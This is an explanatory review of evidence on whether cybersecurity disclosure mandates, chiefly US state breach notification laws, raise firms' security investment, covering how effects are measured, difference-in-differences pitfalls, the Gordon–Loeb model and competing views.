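# Evidence on whether mandated cybersecurity disclosure changes firms' security investment

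## What the disclosure laws require and how their effects are measured

A cybersecurity disclosure mandate is a legal duty to tell customers, investors, the public or a regulator about security incidents or security practices. Such mandates spread through the United States from 2003 and later through Europe, as thefts of personal data grew larger. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the financial information of 147 million people. Most US mandates let firms choose their own protections but require them to report when those protections fail or to describe what they have in place. Legislators hoped that the prospect of disclosure would lead firms to spend more on security. Recent laws governing developers of the most capable AI models rest partly on the same hope.

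Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) gives two purposes for these laws. They should push organisations to invest in security, and they should give people whose data has leaked a chance to protect themselves. A law can achieve the second without the first, because someone who freezes her credit file after a warning letter has less to fear from thieves even if the firm changes nothing. Whether mandates raise security investment (the money, staff and effort that go into preventing, detecting or limiting breaches) is therefore a narrower question than whether they do any good. It is also separate from what firms buy, whether breaches become rarer, and whether anyone punishes a firm for what it discloses. Much of the disagreement over these laws comes from measuring one of these things and drawing conclusions about another.

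### Breach notification laws

A breach notification law requires a firm to tell affected people, and often a regulator, that their personal data was exposed. California enacted the first, SB 1386, in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It requires any business that operates in California and holds computerised personal information to notify every Californian whose "unencrypted personal information was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired" by an unauthorised person. The business must do so "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". The other 49 states and the District of Columbia followed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) tabulates all 51 laws. More than forty of them took effect between 2005 and 2009, and the last two, in Alabama and South Dakota, in 2018. Congress has never passed a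 general breach notification law, though federal rules cover particular sectors such as health care.

The laws share a basic structure but differ in most other respects, including what triggers the duty to notify. In Vaaler and Greenwood's table, 33 of the 51 laws impose the duty once an unauthorised person has acquired the data. In another 14, access to the data is enough. Arizona, Hawaii, Idaho and Maine require misuse or a risk of misuse. Thirty of the laws also excuse a firm from giving notice if the firm itself expects no harm to the people concerned.

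California's law also made an exception for encrypted data, so a firm that encrypts its customer files can lose them without having to notify anyone. This rewards spending on encryption, whether or not the money would do more good elsewhere. Some states have since extended the duty to encrypted data. Many states follow California in requiring notice without "unreasonable delay", while others set a number of days. Vermont allows 45 days to notify customers and 14 to notify the attorney general. Since 2016, California has required notices to follow a set format with headings on what happened and how. Massachusetts forbids firms to say how the breach occurred or how many people it affected, which gives customers little basis for comparing firms that have had breaches.

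Only some states require firms to report breaches to the attorney general, who can then seek court orders, compensation for consumers and civil penalties. Attorneys general from different states can also work together, as they did in the investigation of Uber's data breach that ended in a $148 million settlement in 2018. Some states also publish the reports they receive; Vaaler and Greenwood list fourteen that had begun doing so by 2019.

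Almost every state lets its attorney general sue over a violation, but only some let individuals sue. In those states, Kesari notes, plaintiffs generally must show that the firm was negligent and can recover only their actual losses. California's later privacy statute is an exception, allowing damages of at least $100 a record. A plaintiff in federal court must also show an injury, and the courts of appeals have disagreed about what counts. The First Circuit held in 2012 that a threat of future harm was not enough. In 2016, in a case about stolen restaurant payment data, the Seventh Circuit accepted an increased risk of fraudulent charges as an injury.

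State breach notification laws vary widely in strength, so a study that records only whether each state has a law estimates an average effect across all of them. That average could be weak even if some provisions have a strong effect.

### Mandates for investors and regulators

Listed companies must also disclose information to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, issued guidance in 2011 and 2018 on what these companies should disclose about cybersecurity. In July 2023, it adopted a binding rule that covers individual incidents and how companies manage cyber risk.

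Other mandates send reports to regulators:

- **GDPR.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to report most breaches of personal data to a national authority within 72 hours. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to seek changes, including longer deadlines and a review of which breaches need reporting, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed in early November that no obligation had yet changed, and talks with the European Parliament must wait, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), until the Parliament has its own position.
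- **NIS2.** This EU directive on the security of important networks and services requires an alert within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 and a final report within a month, as IDC (2025) sets out. National legislation was due by October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would take Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's highest court for failing to implement the directive, as The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026) reported.
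- **CIRCIA.** The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duties do not yet bind anyone: the final rule was still under White House review on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

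NIS2 imposes minimum cybersecurity requirements as well as reporting duties, as Skadden's *European Commission Announces Potential NIS2 Cybersecurity Reform With Implementation Well Underway* (2026) explains. Unlike the American state laws, it therefore contains a security duty, a legal duty to have certain protections. If firms under NIS2 spend more on security, the reporting duties may not have contributed to the increase. Those duties also vary by country, and ECSO's *NIS2 Directive Transposition Tracker* gives the example of Cyprus, where the early warning is due within six hours.

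### Incident disclosure and practice disclosure

Equifax's announcement of its 2017 breach was an incident disclosure, meaning one triggered by a particular attack. A listed company's yearly account of who oversees its cyber risk, and how, is a practice disclosure, which is required whether or not the company has been breached.

Incident disclosure and practice disclosure put pressure on different firms. Incident disclosure applies to firms that know they have suffered a breach. Other firms face only the possibility of having to disclose, and how much they spend to avoid it depends on how likely they think a breach is and how bad they expect the announcement to be. California's law ties the duty to "discovery or notification of the breach", so a firm with poor monitoring discovers less and has less to disclose. Spending more on detection can therefore increase the number of notification letters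 a firm must send. Practice disclosure applies to every covered firm every year, but the firm writes the description itself and outsiders can seldom check it, so the legal department may improve the description without any increase in security spending.

### Security investment and its proxies

Firms rarely publish their security budgets. Even a published budget would be an incomplete measure, because replacing old computers, moving to a cloud provider or training staff can improve security without being recorded as security spending. Researchers therefore use observable proxies for security investment.

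Software age is among the more direct measures of security investment. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) collected data on when 213,810 public and private companies updated their web-server software and applied security patches, in the years before and after California's law. The measure is useful because it records behaviour, covers private as well as listed companies, and does not depend on a breach having occurred. However, it covers only outward-facing systems, and a company can keep its web server current while neglecting the internal database that holds customer records. An update can also cost almost nothing, so a change in software age reflects attention to security more than spending on it.

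Encryption is a real security measure, and firms usually adopt it deliberately. But its adoption is hard to interpret as a proxy for the effect of notification laws, because many of these laws exempt encrypted data. A rise in encryption after such a law may reflect firms buying the exemption, perhaps with money taken from other protections. Encryption adoption also does not measure whether firms spent more on security in total or whether they guard their decryption keys.

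*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, a study of the state laws, measures firms' responses by the appointment of executives who specialise in information technology and by repairs to weaknesses in IT-related internal controls. Researchers can observe both mainly at large companies with reporting obligations. An appointment shows who holds responsibility, but it costs little compared with a security programme, and the new executive may lack a budget or the authority to delay a product.

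Job postings are a closer measure of security spending, since staff account for a large part of security costs. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) examines hiring after breaches. Postings data don't show whether vacancies were filled, and they leave out outsourced work and software purchases. The timing of the hiring is a more serious problem. The same paper cites earlier research showing that preventive investment is cheaper and works better, but that firms mostly invest after a breach. If so, a burst of hiring after a breach may be a response to the breach itself, and would have happened even if the law hadn't required disclosure.

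Security budgets reported in surveys are the only proxy measured in money. They depend on what managers choose to report, how each firm defines "security spending," and who responds. To measure a law's effect, researchers would also need to have surveyed the same firms since before it took effect, which was more than twenty years ago for California's law.

Some researchers infer the effects on a firm from its shareholders' response instead of measuring them directly. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* uses the cost of equity, roughly the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares, which should fall if the company becomes less exposed to cyber risk. It may also fall because investors now expect to hear about breaches promptly, even if security hasn't changed, so the paper also examines cybersecurity investment.

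Breach counts are the most common measure of the laws' effects, but the least direct measure of investment. They depend on attackers as much as on defenders, so a firm may double its security budget and suffer as many breaches as before if criminals improve at the same pace. Breaches are also counted only if somebody finds and publicises them. Vaaler and Greenwood used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit database that draws on state and federal agencies and press reports and had more than 9,000 incidents by January 2022. Its records begin in 2005, two years after California's law took effect, so researchers cannot use it to measure the effect of that law, which was the first and perhaps the most consequential.

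### Difference-in-differences

Whichever proxy researchers use, they have to separate a law's effect from other changes over the same period. Security software improved throughout the 2000s, for example, and hackers became more skilled. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the proxy among firms the law covers with the change among firms it does not cover.

In a hypothetical example, one state adopts a notification law and its neighbour does not, and the proxy for security investment is the share of firms running up-to-date server software.

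| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| State without the law | 48% | 56% | +8 points |

Comparing the state with the law before and after suggests an effect of 12 points, while comparing the two states only after the law suggests 6. The difference-in-differences estimate is 12 − 8 = 4 points, because it subtracts the neighbour's 8-point change as an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

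The whole method depends on the assumption that the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the states were moving in parallel before the law. Vaaler and Greenwood do this by estimating the gap between the states for each year from four years before a law to ten years after it.

With many states and many years, the standard version is a regression known as two-way fixed effects. In Vaaler and Greenwood's study it takes the form

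*Y*<sub>jt</sub> = β · *Law*<sub>jt</sub> + ϱ<sub>j</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>jt</sub>

where *Y* is the number of breaches (or the logarithm of the number of records exposed) in state *j* and year *t*, and *Law* equals one once the state has a notification law and zero before. The term ϱ absorbs lasting differences between states, such as California's size. The term τ absorbs whatever changed in all states in the same year, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the law, here from 765 observations: 51 jurisdictions over 15 years.

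### Where the comparison goes wrong

Notification laws apply based on where a firm's customers live, but studies often classify firms by where they are headquartered. A retailer based in Ohio with customers in Los Angeles came under California's law in 2003, three years before Ohio had its own. A study that classifies firms by headquarters would wrongly treat the retailer as not covered until 2006.

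The resulting error pushes the estimate toward zero. Suppose that half the firms in the neighbouring state sell to customers across the border and respond to the law as firms there do. The neighbour's rise becomes 10 points instead of 8, and the estimate falls from 4 points to 2. If all its firms respond, the estimate is zero, whatever the law's actual effect. A finding of no effect is therefore weaker evidence about national companies, which hold most of the data, than about small local ones. Breach databases can introduce further error by assigning every record in a large breach to the firm's home state. Vaaler and Greenwood acknowledge this and recommend repeating the analysis with smaller firms, whose customers are more likely to live nearby.

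Breach counts are hard to interpret because a disclosure law can raise the number of known breaches while the true number falls. Suppose 100 breaches occur each year and 20 become known. If 80 occur each year after a law passes and half become known, the true number has fallen by a fifth, but the recorded number has doubled from 20 to 40. Guo and Fluharty (2024) state in *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior* that the laws increase the frequency of disclosed incidents, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse takes much of its material from states that publish the notices they receive.

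Vaaler and Greenwood address this distortion partly with the year term τ, which accounts for a nationwide rise in reporting but not for a jump in one state when its attorney general starts posting notices. Their other remedies suit the problem better. They compare the full results with those for health-care breaches, which come largely from a federal source, and with those for breaches that did not come from attorneys general. They also use identity-theft complaints, which victims file themselves, although someone who has just received a breach letter may be more likely to notice a theft and complain. The distortion can hide a real reduction in breaches but can hardly create the appearance of one, so a study that finds fewer recorded breaches after a law, as *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* does, finds them despite the distortion.

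The last difficulty comes from the calendar. When states adopt laws at different times, the regression compares late adopters with states that had no law, but it also compares them with states that adopted earlier. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the problem, calls these "forbidden comparisons", a phrase it takes from the economists Borusyak and Jaravel. They do no damage if a law has its full effect at once and the effect then stays constant. Security budgets seldom move like that. Another invented case shows the harm, with the figures giving the true effect of the law in percentage points:

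| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (law from year 2) | 0 | +2 | +8 |
| Late adopter (law from year 3) | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early adopter gains 2 points relative to the late adopter, which is a valid comparison. Between years 2 and 3, the late adopter gains 2 points while the early adopter, now used as the comparison group, gains 6, so the estimated effect is −4. With two groups and three years, the standard regression takes the simple average of the two results, which is −1, even though the law helped wherever it applied.

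This need not happen in any given study. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, proved that if adoption dates are random, the standard estimator correctly recovers a particular weighted average of the effects. But state legislatures did not choose their dates at random, and the states most worried about data theft probably tended to act sooner. Newer estimators avoid the forbidden comparisons but are less precise. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, since the standard estimator may be wrong on average, while the newer ones are right on average but vary more. Kesari instead uses staggered synthetic control, which compares each adopting state with a weighted blend of other states that resembled it before the law. Murciano-Goroff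 largely avoids the problem by focusing on California alone, provided the comparison stops before other states adopt.

Every state has had a notification law since 2018, so clean comparisons between states with and without one must come from earlier years. The content of the laws still varies, as states add a duty to notify the attorney general or remove the exception for encrypted data.

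## Three views of what disclosure does to security spending

A disclosure-only law requires a firm to report on its security but imposes no security duty, so the law's effect on security investment depends on how managers respond to the prospect of disclosing. The deterrence view is that disclosure makes breaches costlier for firms, which leads them to spend more on prevention. The sceptical view is that spending changes little or not at all. The conditional view is that disclosure raises spending only when combined with other features, such as an attentive audience, enforcement or a security duty.

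### The deterrence view

The case for deterrence begins with the fact that a firm controls its own security but does not bear all the harm when that security fails. The firm's share is its private loss. The rest is external harm, which falls on others, such as customers who suffer identity theft. A firm that considers only its private loss will spend less on security than would be best for society. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, makes the stronger claim that companies "bear none of the costs if your data is compromised". Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed senior executives and found that they gave external harm little if any consideration when deciding what to spend.

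From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Without a mandate, a firm can often keep a breach quiet, and nobody can punish a firm for a breach they have not heard of.
2. A mandate brings the breach to the attention of customers, investors, lawyers and the press.
3. Some customers leave, some victims sue, some investors sell their shares, and the publicity embarrasses the management.
4. These reactions add to the private loss from a breach.
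5. Managers foresee the larger loss and spend more to avoid it.

Schneier reports that supporters used this reasoning to persuade legislators to back the laws. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014) formalize it in *Public disclosure of data breaches*. In their model, a breached firm pays for notices and customer support, loses some of its reputation, and bears a fraction α of the harm to consumers, from 0 (victims recover nothing) to 1 (the firm pays for all of it). Lawsuits raise α, but seldom close to 1, because victims generally recover only part of their financial losses and nothing for their time.

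A similar argument applies to investors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Striking a Balance* holds that transparency should spur investors to support strong security programmes, though it opposes requiring companies to disclose incidents before containing them. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it adopted its 2023 rule, described a more modest aim. He said that companies and investors would benefit from disclosure made in a "more consistent, comparable, and decision-useful way" (quoted in Cooley PubCo 2023). Such disclosure could help investors price shares more accurately even if no company spent more on security.

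### How much more a firm should spend

The last step of the argument, from a larger private loss to more spending, has a standard mathematical treatment. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. Their model remains in use as a guide to security budgets, as Maryland Smith Research (2026) describes. The firm picks the spending *z* that maximises

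(*v* − *S*(*z*)) · *L* − *z*

where *v* is the probability of a breach without the spending, *S*(*z*) is the probability after it, and *L* is the private loss. (Gordon and Loeb fold the chance of an attack into *L*; here an attack is certain.) The first term is the expected loss that the firm avoids and the second is what it pays to avoid it. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm should stop where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

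One of the two formulas that Gordon and Loeb use for the breach probability is, in its simplest form, *S*(*z*) = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how productive the spending is. The stopping rule then becomes *avL*/(*az* + 1)² = 1, which gives

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

In this example, *a* = 0.00001 per dollar, a value from Gordon and Loeb's illustrations, so the first $100,000 of security spending halves the probability of a breach. That probability starts at 40%, and a breach costs the firm $10 million and everyone else $90 million.

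| Loss that the firm takes into account | Best spending | Probability of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (private loss without disclosure) | $532,000 | 6.3% |
| $12 million (disclosure adds 20%) | $593,000 | 5.8% |
| $100 million (private loss plus external harm) | $1,900,000 | 2.0% |

A 20% increase in private loss raises spending by only 11%, because the firm's best level of spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss. The firm would have to face a loss of about $34 million to double its spending. The bottom row gives the socially best level, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) defines using the sum of private loss and external harm. The firm's spending is $1.37 million below that level, and disclosure closes about $60,000 of the gap, or 4%. Disclosure narrows the gap only by increasing the firm's private loss, and here it adds $2 million to that loss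 while others suffer $90 million.

Even so, the extra $60,000 is well spent. It lowers the probability of a breach by about half a percentage point, which is worth about $550,000 if a breach does $100 million in total harm. The deterrence view can therefore be right that disclosure raises spending, and disclosure can be worthwhile, even if the increase is too small for most studies to detect.

The size of the response also depends on the formula. With the same numbers, Gordon and Loeb's other formula, *S*(*z*) = *v*<sup>*az*+1</sup>, gives a starting budget of $393,000, which rises by only 5% when private loss increases by 20%. Under the first formula, a firm whose private loss is below $250,000 should spend nothing extra, so a mandate that raised its loss from $150,000 to $180,000 would leave its budget unchanged. Firms can't easily tell which formula describes them, and Gordon and Loeb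 concede there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities.

Their best-known result is that, under both formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the spending. In the example, it spends 13%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that later work extended the rule to many other formulas but found exceptions. Even a firm that spends the right amount for itself will suffer some breaches, so continued breaches after a mandate don't prove that firms ignored it. The model assumes that the firm cares only about average outcomes, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from its scope.

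### Prevention or damage control

Gordon and Loeb's firm can respond to a larger loss only by preventing breaches. Romanosky and colleagues give it a second option, which is to limit the damage to itself afterwards. Their firm's total expected cost is in effect

*c*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · [*i* + *d*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + *r*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + α*H*(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*)]

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the firm's effort at prevention, *c* is the cost of that effort and *p* is the resulting probability of a breach. The bracket contains the firm's costs from a breach: the investigation *i*, damage control *d*, the remaining loss of reputation *r*, and the firm's share of the expected harm to consumers *H*. Damage control (*x*<sub>2</sub>) includes call centres, credit monitoring for victims and marketing firms that explain how the company is putting things right.

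The bracket plays the same role as *L* in the simpler model. Disclosure increases it, but the firm can reduce it through damage control. The cheaper damage control is, the less reason the firm has to prevent breaches. Consumers' precautions (*y*) have a similar effect, since a customer who freezes her credit file in time has less to sue over. A mandate could thus lead firms to spend much more on handling breaches but hardly more on preventing them. Romanosky and colleagues quote firms that claim "it costs more to secure the system than to suffer the breach".

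Even money spent on prevention may do less good than its amount suggests. Gordon and colleagues consider a firm that already divides a fixed security budget in the best way. Any rule that leads such a firm to divide it differently lowers its security, and the exemption for encrypted data could have this effect. If the budget can grow, or if the firm was dividing it badly, the same rule may improve security.

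### The sceptical view

Lenard and Rubin (2006), in *Much Ado About Notification*, argue that mandates add little because firms already have strong reasons to protect data. They cite a Federal Trade Commission estimate that identity theft cost businesses $50 billion a year and consumers $5 billion. They add that share prices fell sharply after card thefts even before any state required notice to consumers. If firms bear about 90% of the cost, their security spending should already be close to the best level.

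Lenard and Rubin also don't expect customers to react strongly. They estimate the expected loss of a person whose data has leaked at $20, based on a figure attributed to Visa that thieves misuse 2% of compromised cards and a cost of about $1,000 per victim. Prompt notice might save half of that. Placing a fraud alert or closing an account is inconvenient and takes time, so most people who receive a letter reasonably do nothing. The expected loss is probably also too small to make many of them change banks.

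The 90% figure supports less than Lenard and Rubin conclude from it. It is the share borne by businesses as a group, but a firm's incentive to invest in security depends on the share it bears when it loses data. When a thief uses a stolen card number, the merchant or the issuing bank usually pays, and the number may have leaked from someone else. Lenard and Rubin mention a card processor, CardSystems, that had no relationship with the cardholders whose data it lost. By their figures, each victim's time is worth $450, and including it raises the consumers' share to about a sixth.

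Lenard and Rubin also concede that the threat to a firm's reputation may lead it to improve security. They worry that firms will overreact, citing the data brokers LexisNexis and ChoicePoint, which restricted access to personal information after publicised breaches. They consider this a drawback because it deprives other businesses of useful data. But restricting access to Social Security numbers is also a security measure, so the example supports the deterrence view at least as much as their own.

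Schneier accepts that disclosure can shame a firm into better security, but he thinks the shame wears off. When ChoicePoint revealed in February 2005 that it had sold data on 145,000 people to criminals, the press covered the story heavily and the company's shares fell. Breaches at LexisNexis and Citigroup followed, and as the announcements multiplied the press lost interest. Firms still had to pay to mail the notices, which Schneier says they often turned into marketing. California allows cheaper forms of notice once the cost would exceed $250,000, so Lenard and Rubin treat that sum as the maximum. Adding $250,000 to the $10 million loss in the example above raises the best level of security spending by about $8,000, or 1.5%. Schneier still supports the laws because he thinks firms owe their customers the truth and researchers need the statistics.

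Sceptics could also argue that a firm can satisfy a duty to disclose its security practices with boilerplate. Gordon and colleagues found that until a company suffers a significant breach, it discloses extremely little about cyber risk, mostly in standard wording. They quote Lockheed Martin's 2013 annual report: "we believe our threat detection and mitigation processes and procedures are adequate". A company with excellent security and one with mediocre security could both publish that sentence, so it gives investors no basis for rewarding the first or punishing the second.

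### The incentive not to look

Disclosure may even reduce spending on detection, since a firm need not announce a breach that it never discovers. Suppose a breach costs a firm $10 million if nobody notices it and $8.5 million if the firm catches it early. Without a mandate, catching it early saves the firm $1.5 million. If the firm must then disclose the breach at a cost of $2 million, it ends up $500,000 worse off than if it had not noticed the breach. This gives the firm a reason to cut back on monitoring, even though its customers would still benefit from early detection.

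Poor detection also weakens the incentive to prevent breaches. If only half of all breaches are detected, a disclosure cost of $2 million adds an expected $1 million to the private loss. In the earlier example, spending then rises by about 6% instead of 11%.

Penalties do not easily solve this problem. *Cybersecurity reporting mandates could make us more vulnerable, not less*, an opinion piece that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, asserts that fines for late reports encourage firms to "turn a blind eye to attacks". Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, formally model a related difficulty. A regulator can audit firms and punish those with unreported breaches, but it cannot tell from an audit whether a firm concealed a breach or never noticed it. Punishing only proven concealment spares firms that never noticed their breaches, while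 punishing every unreported breach also penalises firms that looked carefully and missed something. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to find a penalty level at which the law benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help.

But a firm that stops looking for breaches may still have to disclose them. Romanosky and colleagues note that payment processors, law enforcement and customers sometimes discover a breach first, as happened at Neiman Marcus and Target. By then, the thieves have had longer to do damage. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest for breaches that outsiders are unlikely to trace to the firm, such as the theft of trade secrets or a stealthy intrusion by a foreign government.

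### The conditional view

People who hold the conditional view accept that disclosure reveals failures but doubt that this is enough to correct them. A customer who receives a breach letter rarely knows whether the firm was careless or unlucky, or whether its competitors are any safer. Her loss may be too small, or too hard to trace to the breach, to justify a lawsuit. Disclosure therefore puts real pressure on a firm only if someone can interpret the information and act on it.

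Kesari argues that market mechanisms alone are unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators have an important role. He reasons that consumers know best how a breach hurt them, while a regulator is better placed to find out whether the firm's practices were negligent. Consumers who receive a breach letter can describe the harm but not the fault behind it, whereas an attorney general who receives a report has the power to investigate both.

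Another possible condition is that firms' disclosures are comparable. Investors can pressure weak firms only if they can identify them, which requires firms to report the same things in the same way. Gensler's call for consistent and comparable disclosure fits this version of the view better than it fits simple deterrence.

According to Kesari, the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that data security law fails because it concentrates on the organisations that suffer breaches and neglects the companies that write vulnerable software. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, *a* may be low, because a hospital or a retailer can spend heavily on security and still run software it cannot fix. Disclosure could then raise its security budget with little effect on breaches. The argument implies that software makers should be placed under a duty, which better breach letters could not replace.

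Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, summarise Laube and Böhme's finding that compulsory reports to an authority improve social welfare only under certain conditions, which include low disclosure costs and strong links between firms' security. The need for low disclosure costs can conflict with deterrence, which works by making disclosure costly, whereas a regulator needs those costs to be low if it wants prompt and candid reports that it can use to warn other firms. It is hard to achieve both aims with the same law unless it separates a confidential report to the regulator from a later public announcement.

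### Shared information and the value of waiting

Disclosure could also affect spending without punishing anyone, because firms could learn from it which threats are worth paying to prevent. Gordon and colleagues make this argument using real options theory, which concerns the value of being able to postpone an investment. Waiting is valuable when the benefit is uncertain and the money is hard to recover, and both are common in security. The theory helps explain why many firms put off security spending until after a breach.

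In Gordon and colleagues' hypothetical example, a firm can pay $1 million, with no refund, to hire a security consultancy for the year. The contract is equally likely to save $40,000 or $200,000 a month, and the firm will know which after one month.

- **Sign now.** The expected saving is $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year, for a net gain of $440,000.
- **Wait a month.** The firm signs only if the savings prove high, and then gains 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million. This happens half the time, so waiting is worth $600,000.

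Waiting is better by $160,000, even though it leaves the firm less protected for a month. Now suppose the firm joins a group whose members share details of their breaches and defences, and the firm can use these details to predict the savings with 85% accuracy. If the prediction is high, signing at once is worth $1.112 million on average and waiting $1.02 million, so the firm signs. If the prediction is low, it waits, which is worth $180,000. The average of $1.112 million and $180,000 is $646,000, $46,000 more than the firm could expect without the group.

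Sharing affects when the firm invests more than how much it invests. The probability that the firm signs at some point during the year rises only from 50% to 57.5%, and the whole increase comes from wrongly high predictions. With perfect information, the firm would sign as often as before, but sooner. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the mistaken spending may still benefit society, because the firm ignored harm to others when it judged the contract not worth buying.

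This supports some disclosure mandates more than others, depending on what firms have to disclose. In the example, the firm signs early only if the shared information is more than 72% accurate. The group reaches that accuracy by exchanging detailed reports and excluding firms that contribute nothing. A breach letter to customers contains much less information than those reports. Detailed reports to a regulator that passes on the lessons would come closer to what the group shares.

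A mandate could help obtain such reports, because firms have little reason to volunteer them. Naghizadeh and Liu treat sharing as a prisoner's dilemma. All firms would be better off if all disclosed their breaches, because each gains from what the others reveal. But whatever the others do, each firm does better by concealing its own breaches, which spares it embarrassment and lost business. A legal duty can make firms file reports, but outsiders cannot easily verify that the reports are honest and complete.

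Other models predict that sharing reduces spending. Cai and Zhao (2023), in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment*, object that Gordon and colleagues treat the odds as fixed in advance, when they depend on an attacker who chooses whether to strike. In their model, shared information helps a firm invest mainly when an attack is under way, so the firm can deter the attacker while investing less often overall. Naghizadeh and Liu describe an earlier model by Gordon and co-authors in which firms substitute each other's information for their own spending. Compulsory sharing lowers their budgets but can still leave society better off. A fall in spending after a mandate could therefore mean that firms were protecting themselves more efficiently, and only evidence on breaches could distinguish this from neglect.

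### Where the views disagree on the facts

Much of the dispute is about how much disclosure adds to a firm's private loss, and for how long. The deterrence view holds only if the added loss is large enough to affect security budgets. Lenard and Rubin expect it to be small because markets punish breaches anyway, while Schneier expects it to shrink as breaches become routine. A fall in a company's share price after an announcement does not isolate the loss due to disclosure, since the breach itself may have caused the fall.

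The views also differ over what firms do when their private loss rises. On the deterrence view, firms should buy protection, so proxies such as software updates and security hiring should improve before any breach occurs. Sceptics expect firms to spend the money on lawyers, credit monitoring and carefully worded reports, or not to spend any more at all. They also expect some firms to monitor their systems less, which would be the hardest of these responses to observe because an undetected breach leaves no record.

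The conditional view's prediction is the easiest to test with the state laws, because they differ in who receives the information and what the recipient can do with it. If Kesari is right, laws that require a report to the attorney general should have clearly larger effects than laws that require only a letter to customers. If publicity alone deters firms, the letter should be enough wherever breaches still make the news.

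## What firms bought and changed after breach notification laws

The deterrence view predicts that firms will improve their security before a breach, for fear of having to announce one. Testing this requires records of what ordinary firms did before and after a law was introduced, whether or not they ever suffered a breach. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, compiled such records for California's law. He found that firms in California ran web-server software about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been. Studies of listed companies and interviews with security chiefs also suggest that firms responded. But the interviews and a study of hospitals indicate that much of the effort went into encryption, which spares a firm from having to notify anyone.

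### How current firms kept their web servers

A web server is the program that delivers a site's pages to visitors. Hackers and security experts regularly find flaws in these programs, and suppliers release new versions to fix them. Installing a new version takes staff time, may take the site offline for a while, and may require rewriting old pages to work with the new software.

A web server usually sends visitors the name and version of its software along with the page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that copies public websites, stores this information. Murciano-Goroff started from a list of 271,579 US firms with more than 50 employees and found stored records for the homepages of 213,810 of them. He took one record per firm per month between 2000 and 2018 and looked up when each software version was released. The age of a firm's software is the number of months since that release,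 so it rises until the firm updates.

His test of California's law uses only a small part of these data. To avoid out-of-state firms with Californian customers, he kept only firms whose customers live nearby, such as restaurants, grocers, florists and nursing homes, and dropped those in the neighbouring states of Oregon, Nevada and Arizona. He ended the comparison in 2005, when other states began to pass their own laws. He also left out the period before July 2002, when news of a serious flaw in Apache, the most widely used server software, led firms across the country to update quickly. His comparison therefore starts only about two months before the governor signed the law and a year before it took effect.

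The main result comes from 14,259 sites that ran Apache. Californian firms already had newer software than firms elsewhere, and the law appears to have widened the gap slightly. Murciano-Goroff repeated the estimate in several ways, partly because about a tenth of the records did not show the version number.

| Sites and method | Change in software age | As a share of average age |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, version number visible | 0.33 months newer | 1.7% |
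| Apache, hidden versions counted as the newest available | 0.49 months newer | 2.7% |
| Apache, hidden versions counted as average | 0.36 months newer | 1.9% |
| Apache, California against a blend of other states | 0.25 months newer, not statistically significant | 1.3% |
| Microsoft, version number visible | 0.11 months newer, not statistically significant | 0.2% |

The average Apache site ran software more than 19 months old both before and after the law. Firms with busy websites, which might expect more embarrassment from a breach, responded by only 0.07 to 0.18 months more than others.

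The lack of a measured effect at Microsoft sites is weaker evidence that the law had no effect there than it seems. Microsoft's servers revealed only their major version, so a firm could install every security patch without any visible change. Microsoft also offered a program that downloaded patches and began installing them almost automatically, so firms had less room to improve their patching in response to the law. Still, the comparison included nearly as many Microsoft sites as Apache sites, so the positive finding at Apache sites covers only about half of the firms.

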